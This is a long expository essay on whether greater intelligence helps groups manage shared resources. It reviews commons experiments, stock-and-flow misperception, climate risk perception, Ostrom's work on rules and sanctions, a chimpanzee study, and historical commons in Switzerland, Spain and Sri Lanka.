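Wells reports in a University of Central Florida press release, *General Intelligence Won't Be Enough to Prevent Ecological Disasters, UCF Study Finds*, that 216 students took part. At four students per group, that makes 54 groups, or 27 in each condition if the researchers divided them evenly.

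The researchers measured general intelligence by averaging the college entrance scores of each group's members. They measured social intelligence with a test in which students read a short story and explained what its characters were thinking and intending. For this test they used the lowest score in each group, reasoning that one member who misunderstands the others can ruin an agreement.

Using each group's minimum score rather than its average affects which groups count as socially intelligent. Suppose the members of one group score 10, 9, 9 and 2 on the story test, and those of another all score 5. The first group has the higher average, 7.5 against 5, but the lower minimum, so the study would treat it as less socially intelligent. This may be right, but using averages might have changed the results.

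When the tokens began to grow back more slowly, groups high in both general and social intelligence were the least likely to run out. Groups high in general but low in social intelligence ran out sooner and got a smaller share of the tokens they could have collected. Groups high in social but low in general intelligence also tended to run out sooner than groups high in both, so the effect of one ability depended on the other.

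In simplified form, the researchers' model of how long a group spends with an empty screen is

time = *a* + *bG* + *cS* − *dGS*,

where *G* is the group's general intelligence, *S* is its social intelligence, and *b*, *c* and *d* are positive. One more point of general intelligence changes the time by *b* − *dS*. For example, suppose that *b* is 5 seconds and *d* is 1 second. In a group with a social score of 2, an extra point of general intelligence then adds 3 seconds of empty screen. In a group with a score of 8, it saves 3 seconds.

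The effect of general intelligence changed when the tokens began to grow back faster. Groups with high general intelligence collected a larger share of the available tokens, and high social intelligence gave them no further advantage. Only a group's performance in the previous round significantly predicted how long its screen was empty.

Baggio and colleagues explain the contrast by what each change requires. A group whose resource becomes more plentiful can safely keep its old habits, and needs only to notice that it could collect more. When the resource becomes scarcer, the members must also agree on who will take less. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers counted the players' messages without analysing their content. Baggio, Freeman and Coyle write in *Cognitive diversity and adaptability to (environmental) change* that cooperation broke down in groups high in only one ability,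 which they infer from what happened to the tokens.

The sample is also small for a result that depends on combinations of abilities. Of about 27 groups facing scarcity, probably only a few had both a very high average on the entrance tests and a member who scored very low on the story test. The estimate for such groups therefore depends heavily on the formula being accurate at the extremes.

The study's measure of how much each group's harvesting changed after round three has a further problem. Its formula subtracts the later share of tokens from the earlier one, so a positive value should mean that the group took a smaller share afterwards, but the text treats it as heavier harvesting. It is therefore unclear whether groups high in only one ability harvested more heavily after round three. This problem does not affect the result on how soon the tokens ran out.

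### Whether general intelligence helps by itself

*Cognitive abilities and the resilience of common pool resource systems*, another account of an experiment with this design, reports a larger role for general intelligence. Its groups also harvested for three rounds before the resource fell unexpectedly. Groups with high average general intelligence ran out of the resource less often. Groups with high average social intelligence were better at working out a strategy together, and groups with a mix of people high in each ability were more likely to do well on both counts.

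A larger study by Freeman, Baggio and Coyle (2020) also emphasises the benefits of both abilities. More than 500 students at Utah State University and the University of Texas at San Antonio played a similar game over several years, according to *Anthropologist*, a Utah State press release by Hyatt. Freeman concluded that a community needs both kinds of intelligence to manage a shared resource. He added that social intelligence matters even more when circumstances change, such as when new households start to draw water from an irrigation ditch.

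The 2019 experiment had ethical approval from the same two universities, and the same three researchers led both studies. Some students may therefore have taken part in both, although neither press release mentions an overlap. Until that is clear, it would be unwise to treat either study as independent confirmation of the other.

Their results can be consistent despite the difference in emphasis. With the invented numbers above, general intelligence shortens the time with an empty screen in any group with a social score above 5. If most groups are above that level, a study that averages over all of them will find that general intelligence helps, while one that looks separately at groups with low social scores will find that it harms them.

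It is also uncertain how separate the two abilities are. Baggio and colleagues say that scores for the two are only weakly correlated, while Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite evidence that people with higher IQs are better at predicting others. In a study by Burnham and colleagues (2009), players chose a number between 0 and 100, and whoever came closest to half the average choice won. The winning number was about 17. Players in the top 20% for intelligence chose numbers between 18 and 20 on average, while those in the bottom 30% chose about 45, which would be a good guess only if the average were 90.

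Someone who is very good at predicting strangers' numbers may still be poor at persuading three people to take fewer tokens. The experiments on shared tokens suggest that greater intelligence will help to protect a resource if it helps users understand one another better. But if it improves only their reasoning about the resource and their own gains, they may exhaust a shrinking resource sooner.

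## How well able people understand stocks and shared risks

Experiments suggest that intelligent people do not always understand the resource they share. Many graduate students at elite universities and many fisheries professionals misjudged how a stock grows and shrinks, even when they had good reason to get it right.

### Owners who buy too many boats

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), the Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes looked for causes of overfishing other than the commons problem. He had 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each manage their own copy of the same simulated stock, which had never been fished. Each person had exclusive rights to the fish, so the commons problem could not arise.

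They still overinvested. On average they ended up with 60 per cent more fishing capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. Norwegian and other fisheries had been in a similar state in the preceding decades, with too many boats and tight limits on catches.

Moxnes thinks the likely explanation is "misperception of feedback", which means misjudging how one's own decisions will change the system later. The hypothetical fishery in which a sole owner does best with 40 boats illustrates this. Suppose that each year the stock moves only a quarter of the way towards the level it would eventually reach with the current fleet. The owner buys 10 boats a year until the yearly profit falls.

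| Year | Boats | Stock (% of unfished level) | Profit (value in tons of fish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 98 | 155 |
| 3 | 30 | 93 | 219 |
| 4 | 40 | 87 | 269 |
| 5 | 50 | 81 | 303 |
| 6 | 60 | 73 | 317 |
| 7 | 70 | 65 | 313 |

Profit keeps rising for two years after the fleet has passed its best size, because the boats are still catching fish that built up before anyone fished there. If all 70 boats keep fishing, the stock will fall to 30 per cent and the profit to 70 tons a year. With 40 boats, the profit would have settled at 160 tons a year.

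Moxnes did not compare players of different intelligence, so cleverer players might have made smaller errors. But exclusive rights and a background in fisheries were not enough to prevent the errors.

Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* describes another experiment, in which people set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier herds had badly overgrazed the lichen. Every participant allowed too much grazing. Moxnes blames static mental models, which leave out how the lichen changes over time. For example, if the lichen grows by 100 tons a year and the herd eats 150, cutting the herd by a third stops the decline, but the lichen will recover only if the cut is larger.

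Real managers can ask experts for help, but as Moxnes (2009) points out in *Are advice adhered to?*, participants in most experiments of this kind cannot. A later experiment, in *Challenges for sustainability* (2023), tested whether advice helps people who would otherwise "wait and see", as the boat owner does. Expert advice to act early led to more sustainable decisions, but most of the benefit disappeared when participants also received misleading advice to wait.

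### Why a stock can grow while its inflow falls

Both of Moxnes's experiments involve a stock, which is an amount that builds up or runs down, and flows, which add to it or take from it. A stock grows as long as more flows in than out.

Suppose a bath contains 100 litres of water, the tap adds 20 litres a minute and the drain removes 10. After the first minute, someone gradually turns the tap down so that it adds 2 litres less each minute. Over the first five minutes the water still increases by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 litres, to 130 litres, although the inflow is falling. In the sixth minute the tap adds as much as the drain removes, so the level stays the same, and in the seventh it starts to fall.

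Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere in the same way. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) examined how people think about this buildup. At the time, emissions were about twice the amount that natural processes removed, so slightly lower emissions would have slowed the rise in concentration without stopping it.

The researchers gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a short description of the problem and asked them to sketch the emissions that would make the concentration level off. About 84 per cent of the sketches were inconsistent with how stocks accumulate. Nearly two thirds showed the concentration holding steady while emissions stayed above removals, which is like expecting the water level in a bath to hold steady when water enters faster than it drains.

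This mistake makes delay seem safe. Someone who thinks the concentration will fall as soon as emissions do can reasonably wait for clearer signs of harm before supporting cuts. Sterman and Booth Sweeney note that many Americans consider climate change a serious risk yet think large cuts can wait. People might hold both views because they are impatient or unsure about the damage, but this misunderstanding would also explain why they do.

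### The department store

Students had the same difficulty with problems unrelated to the climate. For *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman showed 173 graduate students, most of them from MIT, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All had taken calculus, and 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

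Almost all of them could tell when the most people entered (96 per cent) and when the most people left (95 per cent), but only 44 per cent could tell when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. Finding when it was fullest needs no arithmetic. The store fills up while more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross, in minute 13. But 29 per cent chose minute 8, when entries exceeded exits by the most, although the store went on filling for another five minutes.

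The researchers attribute this mistake to what they call the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. To test for it directly, they gave 282 other MIT students graphs of people entering and leaving the store and asked them to draw the number of people inside. Almost half drew the wrong pattern, and 71 per cent of the wrong answers exactly matched the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

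Cronin and colleagues tried several ways of making the original questions easier:

- Cutting the graph from 30 minutes to 12 raised scores only slightly, to 52 and 41 per cent on the two harder questions. Students who saw bars instead of lines got 69 and 55 per cent, but the group was too small to rule out chance. Tables and written descriptions were no better than graphs.
- Replacing the store with a bathtub, or with the distance between two cars, did not reliably help.
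- Letting students leave early if they answered correctly did not help on the first attempt. After an experimenter had told them which answers were wrong, about 15 per cent of those who still had the first hard question wrong got it right on the second attempt. They needed 4.6 attempts on average to get both hard questions right, and some never did.
- Asking students first to work out how many people were in an empty store as 10 entered and 5 left each minute had a limited effect. Nearly half got even this wrong, and most of those answered "5" for every minute instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

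The paper concludes that limited mental capacity does not explain the errors, but its evidence does not establish this, because the researchers simplified the task without measuring anyone's intelligence. Only 8 and 16 per cent of undergraduates at George Mason University answered the two harder questions correctly for a graph covering five minutes, much worse than MIT students did with a graph covering a longer period. Differences in intelligence may be part of the reason, but the MIT students were also older and had more mathematical training.

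Specific teaching about accumulation seems to help. Sterman's *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?* tested MIT graduate students who took an introductory course in system dynamics, and found that they did better afterwards and relied less on the correlation heuristic. Students who had already learned calculus evidently needed someone to show them where to apply it. Learning through repeated attempts is less practical, because a real fishery may collapse before people can try again, as Newfoundland's cod fishery did in the early 1990s.

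### Concern about climate change

If misunderstanding explains why the public worries less about climate change than scientists do, people who know more science and are better with numbers should worry more. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a representative sample of 1,540 American adults.

The participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 math problems. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

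People with higher scores rated the risk slightly lower. The correlation with the risk rating was −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Both correlations are weak, and each score accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. Still, they do not support the idea that better-informed people worry more.

People's values mattered much more. Kahan and colleagues asked whether participants favoured a society with clear social ranks or a more equal one, and whether they thought individuals should look after themselves or society should secure everyone's welfare. Those who favoured rank and self-reliance rated the risk at 3.15 on average, compared with 7.4 among those who favoured equality and collective welfare.

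The gap in concern between these two groups was largest among the people with the highest combined scores in science and numeracy. People with higher scores were slightly more concerned in the more worried group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less concerned in the less worried group (−0.12). The two groups also disagreed about nuclear power, and that gap grew with the scores too.

The growth of the gap appears small compared with the gap itself. The two groups' average ratings differed by more than 4 points. If ratings varied as much within each group as in the whole sample, where the standard deviation was 3.4 points, a score one standard deviation higher would go with a gap about 0.7 points wider.

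The survey also doesn't refute Sterman and Booth Sweeney's explanation. It tested general science and arithmetic, and MIT students who are good at both still misunderstand accumulation. It had no question about how soon emissions must fall. Someone could rate the risk at 10 and still wrongly believe there is plenty of time to cut emissions.

### When being wrong costs the believer nothing

Kahan and colleagues suggest that people with high scores use their abilities well, but to fit in with their peers rather than to judge the risk accurately. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about the climate might lose friends. So might an English professor in Boston who tells colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Neither can noticeably change the climate by holding a correct belief or voting on it, so each is better off believing what their friends believe. People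 who are good at finding and interpreting evidence will also be good at defending that belief.

Suppose a climate policy would be worth $1,000 to each of a million voters, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it passes. A voter who supports the policy then gains a tenth of a cent on average. If that voter also loses $50 worth of goodwill at work by supporting it, the voter is better off opposing it. But if most voters do this, the policy fails, and each of them has lost $1,000 to keep $50 worth of goodwill.

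Kahan and colleagues call this the "tragedy of the risk-perception commons". The voters are in much the same position as Hardin's herdsmen. An altruist who understood the policy would still support it, because the possible benefit to everyone else would outweigh the lost goodwill. However, the researchers think people notice and trust evidence that suits their group without realising why, rather than making this calculation consciously.

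The comparison with the pasture is inexact. A herdsman gains by adding an animal whatever his neighbours do, but the refinery worker loses friends only because the others at the refinery disagree with him. If they all changed their minds together, nobody would lose friends. Kahan and colleagues therefore recommend that people from many different communities explain the science and present policies in ways that do not threaten any group's values. They see little use in only making the science clearer.

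All this is an interpretation of correlations, and the authors say that it needs experimental tests.

### The dispute over motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, people's wishes or loyalties affect how they judge evidence. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment testing whether numerate people are more prone to it.

Some participants saw a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of users got better, compared with 84 per cent of non-users, but the cream seems to work at first sight because more users than non-users recovered. Other participants saw the same kind of table about crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

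More numerate participants did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was larger among them than among less numerate participants. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people check the percentages only when they dislike the easy answer.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that experiments like this often confuse the effect of people's political loyalties with the effect of what they already believed. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that handgun bans reduce crime, and then sees a result that is three times as likely if bans increase crime as if they reduce it, should still be 75 per cent sure that bans reduce crime. That person may suspect a mistake in the new evidence without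 being biased. Liberals and conservatives start with different beliefs about guns, so they could react differently to the same table even if both wanted only the truth.

The finding about numeracy has also been hard to repeat. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) found at most weak support for it in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no support for it in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

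The pattern in the 2012 survey has held up better. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) used a different American survey and found that people with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political lines about climate change, and along both political and religious lines about human evolution and the Big Bang. They were not more divided about genetically modified food. These divisions could arise without motivated reasoning if better-informed people know more about what politicians and commentators on their own side think, and trust them.

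### Which mistakes greater ability might correct

Greater intelligence is most likely to help people correct mistakes that lose them money. An owner with 30 boats too many loses money every year, and so has good reason to use a better understanding of fish stocks. Similarly, the high-scoring groups in Baggio and colleagues' experiment earned more by collecting more tokens when the tokens began to grow back faster.

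One person who understands accumulation can advise a whole fishery, as long as the others can tell good advice from bad. More intelligent listeners should be better at this, but if the advisers who gain from delay are also more intelligent, their bad advice would be harder to recognize.

A mistaken belief about the climate does almost no harm to the individual voter who holds it in a large country, so greater ability may not make that belief more accurate. Greater ability might even make the belief harder to correct, because the voter can think of better arguments for it. However, the failed replications are a reason to doubt that this effect is large.

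The users of a small lake have more reason to get the facts right when they vote on a catch limit. If five users decide by majority and each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way, one user's vote decides the result 37.5 per cent of the time. A user who misunderstands how fish breed could easily cause the group to choose the wrong limit, and would then catch fewer fish along with everyone else.

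## Experiments on rules, voting and rank

People of the same ability can ruin a resource under one set of rules and preserve it under another. To measure how much the rules matter, researchers recruit similar players for several versions of a game and vary whether they can talk, fine each other or vote. Few of these experiments measured intelligence, but they show how much a group can gain without becoming any cleverer, which provides a benchmark for judging the safeguard claim.

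### Eight players and two markets

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this by letting some groups make agreements, others punish, and others do both.

Ostrom (2005) describes the game in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*. In every round, each of eight players received either 10 or 25 tokens and divided them between two markets. One market paid 5 cents a token. The other was the common pool, where each token earned 23 − 0.25*X* cents if the group put in *X* tokens. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the pool, or 4.5 per player. But players who care only about their own earnings should put in 8 each, or 64 in total, which gives the group about 40 per cent of the maximum gain from the pool. At 72 tokens the gain is zero, because the pool then pays 5 cents a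 token, the same as the other market.

When the players could not communicate, groups with 10 tokens each got 37 per cent of the possible gain, close to the prediction. Groups with 25 tokens each got −3 per cent, so they would have earned more by leaving the pool alone. Some players later said they had put more into the pool when it had paid over 5 cents in the previous round, and less when it had paid under 5. This sensible-sounding rule pushes the total towards 72 tokens, where the pool pays only 5 cents. Deadman (1997) programmed artificial agents with simple rules of this kind. Their earnings swung in the same way, and they did similarly badly with 25 tokens.

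Better calculation would therefore have helped the 25-token groups, but only to a limited extent. Eight people who calculated perfectly and cared only about money would have raised the group's share from −3 per cent to about 40 per cent.

### Promises and fines

Other groups played ten rounds in silence, then talked in a circle before each later round. They made their choices privately at their terminals and afterwards learned only the group's total. Nobody could enforce a promise, so in theory talking should not have changed their choices.

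Groups with 10 tokens each now got close to 100 per cent of the possible gain, and players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. Groups with 25 tokens each got 62 per cent according to the text of Ostrom's book, or 73 per cent according to its summary table, and broke 13 per cent of their promises. Broken promises can do more damage in the 25-token game. If the others keep to their share of 4.5 tokens, a player with 10 can go over by only 5.5, while a player with 25 earns the most by going over by nearly 16.

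Repeated discussions helped more than a single one. Groups that met again could complain when total investment exceeded the agreed amount, and remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" were often enough to get the unidentified person to comply again.

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five possible reasons why talking helps. Players may come to see themselves as a group, understand the game better, find out who is cooperative, commit themselves aloud, or create and reinforce norms. More intelligent players might need less help understanding the game, but they would still need some way to do the other four things. Talking also helped when the players were unequal. In an experiment by Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), four players had 24 tokens each and four had 8 each, and after talking they came close to the best total for the group.

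Fines worked badly when players could not discuss them first. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom reports that players willingly paid a fee to fine someone else, although a purely selfish player never would. Most of the fines fell on players who had overused the pool, though a few appear to have been revenge. Overuse declined, but the players fined each other so often that the fees and fines cost more than the group gained from better use of the pool.

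Groups did much better when they could talk and decide for themselves whether to have fines. Those that adopted fines got 90 per cent of the possible gain, even after subtracting the cost of the fines. Ostrom calls this the highest return in any of these experiments, but this can only be true of the 25-token game, because talk alone brought the 10-token groups close to 100 per cent.

| Rules | Share of the possible gain |
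|---|---|
| Selfish players who calculate perfectly | about 40% |
| No communication, 10 tokens each | 37% |
| No communication, 25 tokens each | −3% |
| Discussion before every round, 10 tokens each | close to 100% |
| Discussion before every round, 25 tokens each | 62% or 73% |
| Fines that the group chose after a discussion | 90% |

The 90 per cent figure may exaggerate the value of choosing the fines, because the groups that adopted them may have been more cooperative from the start. Van Klingeren and Buskens later ran an experiment comparing chosen and imposed fines. They found only partial support for the advantage of chosen fines, according to collective-action.info's *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning*. They found clearer support in the long term for fines that start small and grow with repeated offences, which Ostrom had noticed in long-lasting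 commons.

### A resource on a screen

Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues (2010) tested the effects of talking and fines in a game more like a real fishery or forest. Players moved figures around a shared screen to collect tokens that could grow back, as in the experiment by Baggio and colleagues. The press release *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking raised the groups' earnings and that the improvement lasted. Costly fines did not improve the harvest.

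Fines without talk therefore had similar results in two quite different games. In the on-screen token game, players also had to decide where and how fast to collect, so a rule such as "4.5 tokens each" would not have been enough. They had to invent a rule that everyone could follow and check.

Players need information to check on each other, but more information does not always reduce overuse. *Role of Information in Governing* (2013) reports that players who knew more about each other's actions depleted the resource faster in the first round. But when players could talk, limiting this information made it harder for them to develop an effective arrangement. If players can't talk about what they see, they may copy the highest earner, who in a commons is the person who takes the most.

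Dubois and colleagues looked for a way to show players examples of restraint while hiding examples of overuse. In their Montpellier experiment, 104 students played the token game for 20 rounds. Some groups saw what every member had taken, without names, while others let each player choose whether to reveal their own figure. Groups with this choice took less on average. Letting players reveal a false figure worked about as well, although the least cooperative players used this freedom strategically, which might reduce the benefit in a longer game.

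### Rules from outside, and rules people already hold

Students in a laboratory may not behave like people who live off a forest. Ostrom describes experiments that Cardenas ran in Colombian schoolhouses with over 200 forest users, who chose how much to harvest in a game with the same mathematical structure as the students' game. The forest users' results were broadly similar to the students', both when participants could talk to each other and when they could not.

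Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) compared communication with regulation. After ten rounds of the basic game, people from five villages could talk to each other. People from five other villages received a rule limiting each person's time in the forest to the amount that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection in each round. The villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who could talk.

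The rule was the right one, so this group knew what to do. But with one inspection in 16 rounds, a fine has to be more than 16 times the gain from cheating to deter someone who cares only about money. Ostrom connects the result with other studies in which outside regulation weakened people's willingness to hold back voluntarily. That may have happened here too, but we would see the same difference between the two sets of villages if talk had simply helped more than a weak rule did.

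Many players limit what they take even without a fine, because they think it is right. In *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024) estimated how much this motive matters in experiments in China and Spain. In the commons game, players made one decision a day for 35 days, in groups of six that changed daily. Before each decision, they said how much they thought people ought to take and what they expected the others to do and approve of.

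The researchers modelled each choice as a weighted average of these beliefs and the choice that would earn the player the most money. In the commons game and a second game about averting a disaster, people's own view of what was right tended to have the most weight and money the least. Asking people what was right just before they chose could have increased the weight of that view, although the order of the questions made no difference in the version of the disaster game that tested this.

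People differ in how willing they are to follow a rule that leaves them worse off, and a group may need enough rule-followers to sustain a shared resource. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* describes a game in which a resource that grows back fast enough should survive even if everyone is selfish. In the laboratory, fast growth was necessary for the resource to survive, but not sufficient. The researchers had measured beforehand how willing each player was to follow such a rule, and the number of rule-followers in a group also mattered.

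### Voting for people who cannot vote

In all these games, players who hold back can benefit later. *Cooperating with the Future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which they cannot. A group of five shares 100 units, and each player may take up to 20. If the group takes no more than 50, the pool refills for the next group of five. If it takes more, all later groups get nothing. The present group earns most by taking everything, and later groups cannot reward or punish it.

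When players chose individually, the groups almost always destroyed the resource. Most players were willing to hold back, but a minority took far more than their share. In other groups, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median amount, the middle one when the votes are put in order. These groups consistently left the resource for their successors.

Suppose the five players want to take 6, 8, 10, 20 and 20 units. If each takes what they want, the total is 64 and the next group gets nothing. If they vote and each takes the median, 10, the total is 50 and the pool recovers. The two greedy players can't raise the median by voting for more, because 10 stays in the middle. Using the average vote would not protect the pool, because the average is 12.8 and five players taking 12.8 each would again take 64.

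Even a small greedy minority makes this difference important. Suppose 30 per cent of people would take 20 units and everyone else would take 10. Five people chosen at random who decide separately will leave enough only if none of them is greedy, which happens 17 per cent of the time. If they vote, they will leave enough unless at least three are greedy, so the resource survives 84 per cent of the time. But when three or more are greedy, everyone has to take 20, including those who wanted to leave something.

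Hauser and his colleagues give another reason why voting worked. Some people will hold back only if others do too, and a binding vote assures them that others will. These players don't need to be good at guessing what strangers will do, because everyone has to follow the result.

Most players in this game voted to protect future generations at some cost to themselves, which also bears on the worry that selfish voters have no reason to protect people who are not yet born. But the cost was small, and they might vote differently if it were a large part of their income. The researchers also imposed the voting rule, whereas users of a real resource would first have to agree to be bound by one.

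### When only some are bound

Voting stopped protecting the resource when it bound only part of the group. If two of the five players are not bound by the vote and take 20 units each, the other three can take only 10 units between them without ruining the pool. That leaves them each with a third of an equal share, and the next group benefits only if all three accept this.

Ostrom also describes a similar result from Schmitt, Swope and Walker (2000), who used a version of the two-market game with 25 tokens. Only six of the eight players could talk before each round. When the other two could invest as much as they liked, the group got only 6 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 73 per cent when all eight could talk. When those two had to invest between 4 and 12 tokens each, the group got 80 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each version only three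 times, and the groups with this limit had also done better before anyone talked.

The outsiders did more harm than their own investments can explain. The players saw only the total for all eight, so a member of the six could break an agreement and let the others blame the outsiders. This made the six less likely to reach an agreement, and they broke the ones they reached more often. Adding two clever negotiators to the six would not have solved this problem. A limit on the outsiders helped, and a record of each player's investments might have helped too.

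### Children and chimpanzees

If protecting a shared resource required great intelligence, young children and other apes should be very bad at it. *Chimpanzee groups achieve sustainable resource use in a common-pool resource dilemma* (Sutherland, Haun and Sánchez-Amaro, 2026) summarises two experiments in which Koomen and Herrmann (2018) tested this. About 40 per cent of pairs of six-year-olds in Germany sustained a resource that would collapse if they took too much. The pairs that sustained it longest talked, made rules and ended up with more equal shares.

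Pairs of chimpanzees succeeded about as often, but in a different way. In the most successful pairs, one animal was clearly dominant and took most of the food while the other kept away. The resource lasted because the dominant chimpanzee had it almost to itself, like the lake's sole owner.

Sutherland and colleagues tested whether this would also work in larger groups, using 15 chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo in 17 pairs and 7 groups of four, over 708 trials. The chimpanzees could reach a kilogram of yoghurt in a bowl only by dipping sticks into it. There was one stick for each chimpanzee, and the sticks also held up the bowl's lid. If the chimpanzees removed every stick and didn't put one back, the lid closed within 10 seconds and the trial ended.

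The groups of four chimpanzees kept the bowl open for an average of 168 seconds, compared with 70 for the pairs. The researchers had expected the groups of four to do worse, because a dominant chimpanzee would find it harder to control three others.

The longer time alone doesn't prove restraint, because four sticks would take longer to disappear than two even if the chimpanzees ignored the lid. The researchers therefore ran trials without a lid, in which removing the last stick did no harm. Groups of four removed the last stick after 82 seconds without the lid and 165 seconds with it, so they evidently responded to the danger of losing the yoghurt. Pairs took 44 seconds without the lid and 56 seconds with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

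Larger groups may also have succeeded because only one animal has to hold back. If each chimpanzee has a 30 per cent chance of leaving its stick in place, the chance that at least one stick stays in place is 51 per cent in a pair and 76 per cent in a group of four. Sutherland and colleagues accept that this could be part of the explanation, but they point out that pairs containing the most restrained chimpanzees did not last as long as the best groups of four.

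Dominance also did not have the effect the researchers had predicted. Groups of four tended to last longer when the highest-ranking chimpanzee held a stick for a smaller share of the time. Groups whose members often stayed close to each other also tended to last longer, especially if those members were similar in rank. These findings are less certain than the difference between pairs and groups of four, because they rest on only seven groups drawn from the same 15 animals. The researchers also examined the highest-ranking animal's share only after seeing the earlier results.

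The chimpanzees never took turns or shared sticks, and shares tended to be less equal in longer trials. They kept the bowl open without a fair agreement and without much foresight, since they only had to avoid something that would happen within seconds. This is a counterexample to the idea that only highly intelligent or fair-minded users can preserve a resource. The researchers did not compare more and less intelligent chimpanzees, so the result is not evidence that intelligence is useless.

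We also can't use these results to rank chimpanzees against children or adults, because the groups differed in what they could gain, whether they could talk, and what they had to do to avoid a collapse. Sutherland and colleagues have begun testing children with their own task, which should allow a fairer comparison. The yoghurt never grew back, so no chimpanzee had to judge how much to leave for later. One chimpanzee could also save the bowl for the other three by leaving its stick alone, which no single fisher can do for a fishery.

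## Evidence from real commons, countries and the AI race

In laboratory games, researchers write most of the rules, and a player who ruins the resource loses a few dollars. People who live off a pasture or a canal have to make their own rules, and some have maintained them for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) compared places where users had sustained such rules with places where they had failed.

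### A Swiss alp

Törbel is a mountain village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its farmers own their gardens, grain fields and hay meadows privately, but they share the forest and the alp, the high pasture where their cows spend the summer. In 1483 the villagers formed an association to regulate both. A rule from 1517 allowed each citizen to send only as many cows to the alp as he could feed through the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting found the villagers still enforcing it in the twentieth century.

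Under this rule, a family with enough hay for four cows can't buy ten more in spring, fatten them on the shared pasture and sell them in autumn. Cheating is easy to detect because the herdsmen count each family's cows on arrival to work out its share of the summer's cheese. The official who fines a cheat keeps half the fine.

Under this rule, the villagers also don't have to estimate how much grazing the alp can sustain, because the private meadows produce only enough hay for a limited herd. But if farmers could buy cheap hay from elsewhere, the same rule would let too many cows onto the alp.

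Another rule removes the incentive to cheat when timber is divided. The village forester marks the trees, and teams from the households that need timber cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. A lottery then decides who gets which stack, so no team gains by making one stack bigger. Under a separate rule, outsiders who buy land in Törbel get no right to the alp or the forest unless the existing members admit them.

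The land has stayed productive for centuries, and Ostrom found few reports of overgrazing on Swiss alps in general. The rules may not be the only reason, since late marriage and emigration kept Törbel's population down until the nineteenth century.

### Water courts in Valencia

Around Valencia in eastern Spain, thousands of small farms depend on the River Turia. Eighty-four farmers met in a monastery in 1435 to approve rules for sharing the water of two canals, and many of the rules were already old.

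When water is short, as it usually is, the farms along a canal take turns. When the water reaches a farm, the farmer opens a gate and takes as much as the crops need, without wasting any. Then the next farmer does the same. Anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round.

The next farmer in line is therefore usually nearby, watching. While he waits for water, he has a strong reason to stop his neighbour from taking too long, and watching takes him almost no effort. These incentives counter the free-riding that theorists had expected in monitoring too, where whoever catches a thief does the work while everyone benefits.

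The farmers also pay guards to patrol the canals. The farmers on each canal elect a chief official, who must farm land there himself. On Thursday mornings, the officials from seven canals hold a court outside Valencia's cathedral, without lawyers, and decide each case on the spot. An official takes no part in deciding cases from his canal.

Detailed records survive from Castellón, which had a similar system and imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total. The records list about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some, but even if they caught only one theft in four, farmers passed up about 97 per cent of their chances to steal.

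They did so even though the fines were usually no more than a few pennies and stolen water could save a crop. Ostrom's explanation is that most farmers were willing to obey as long as most others did. A small fine and some public embarrassment reminded the offender of the rule and reassured everyone else that the guards were watching. If Castellón's farmers had responded to a single theft by defecting forever, as players do in the simplest repeated games, cooperation would have ended within days.

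### Too many nets at Mawelle

The fishers of Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, were also good at designing rules. Their nets were half a mile long and took at least eight men to haul onto the beach. They could use only two nets at once, and the first catch of the morning was usually the best, so they worked out a rotation that gave every net its turn at dawn on each side of the beach. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although the village was so violent that three men were murdered during his stay.

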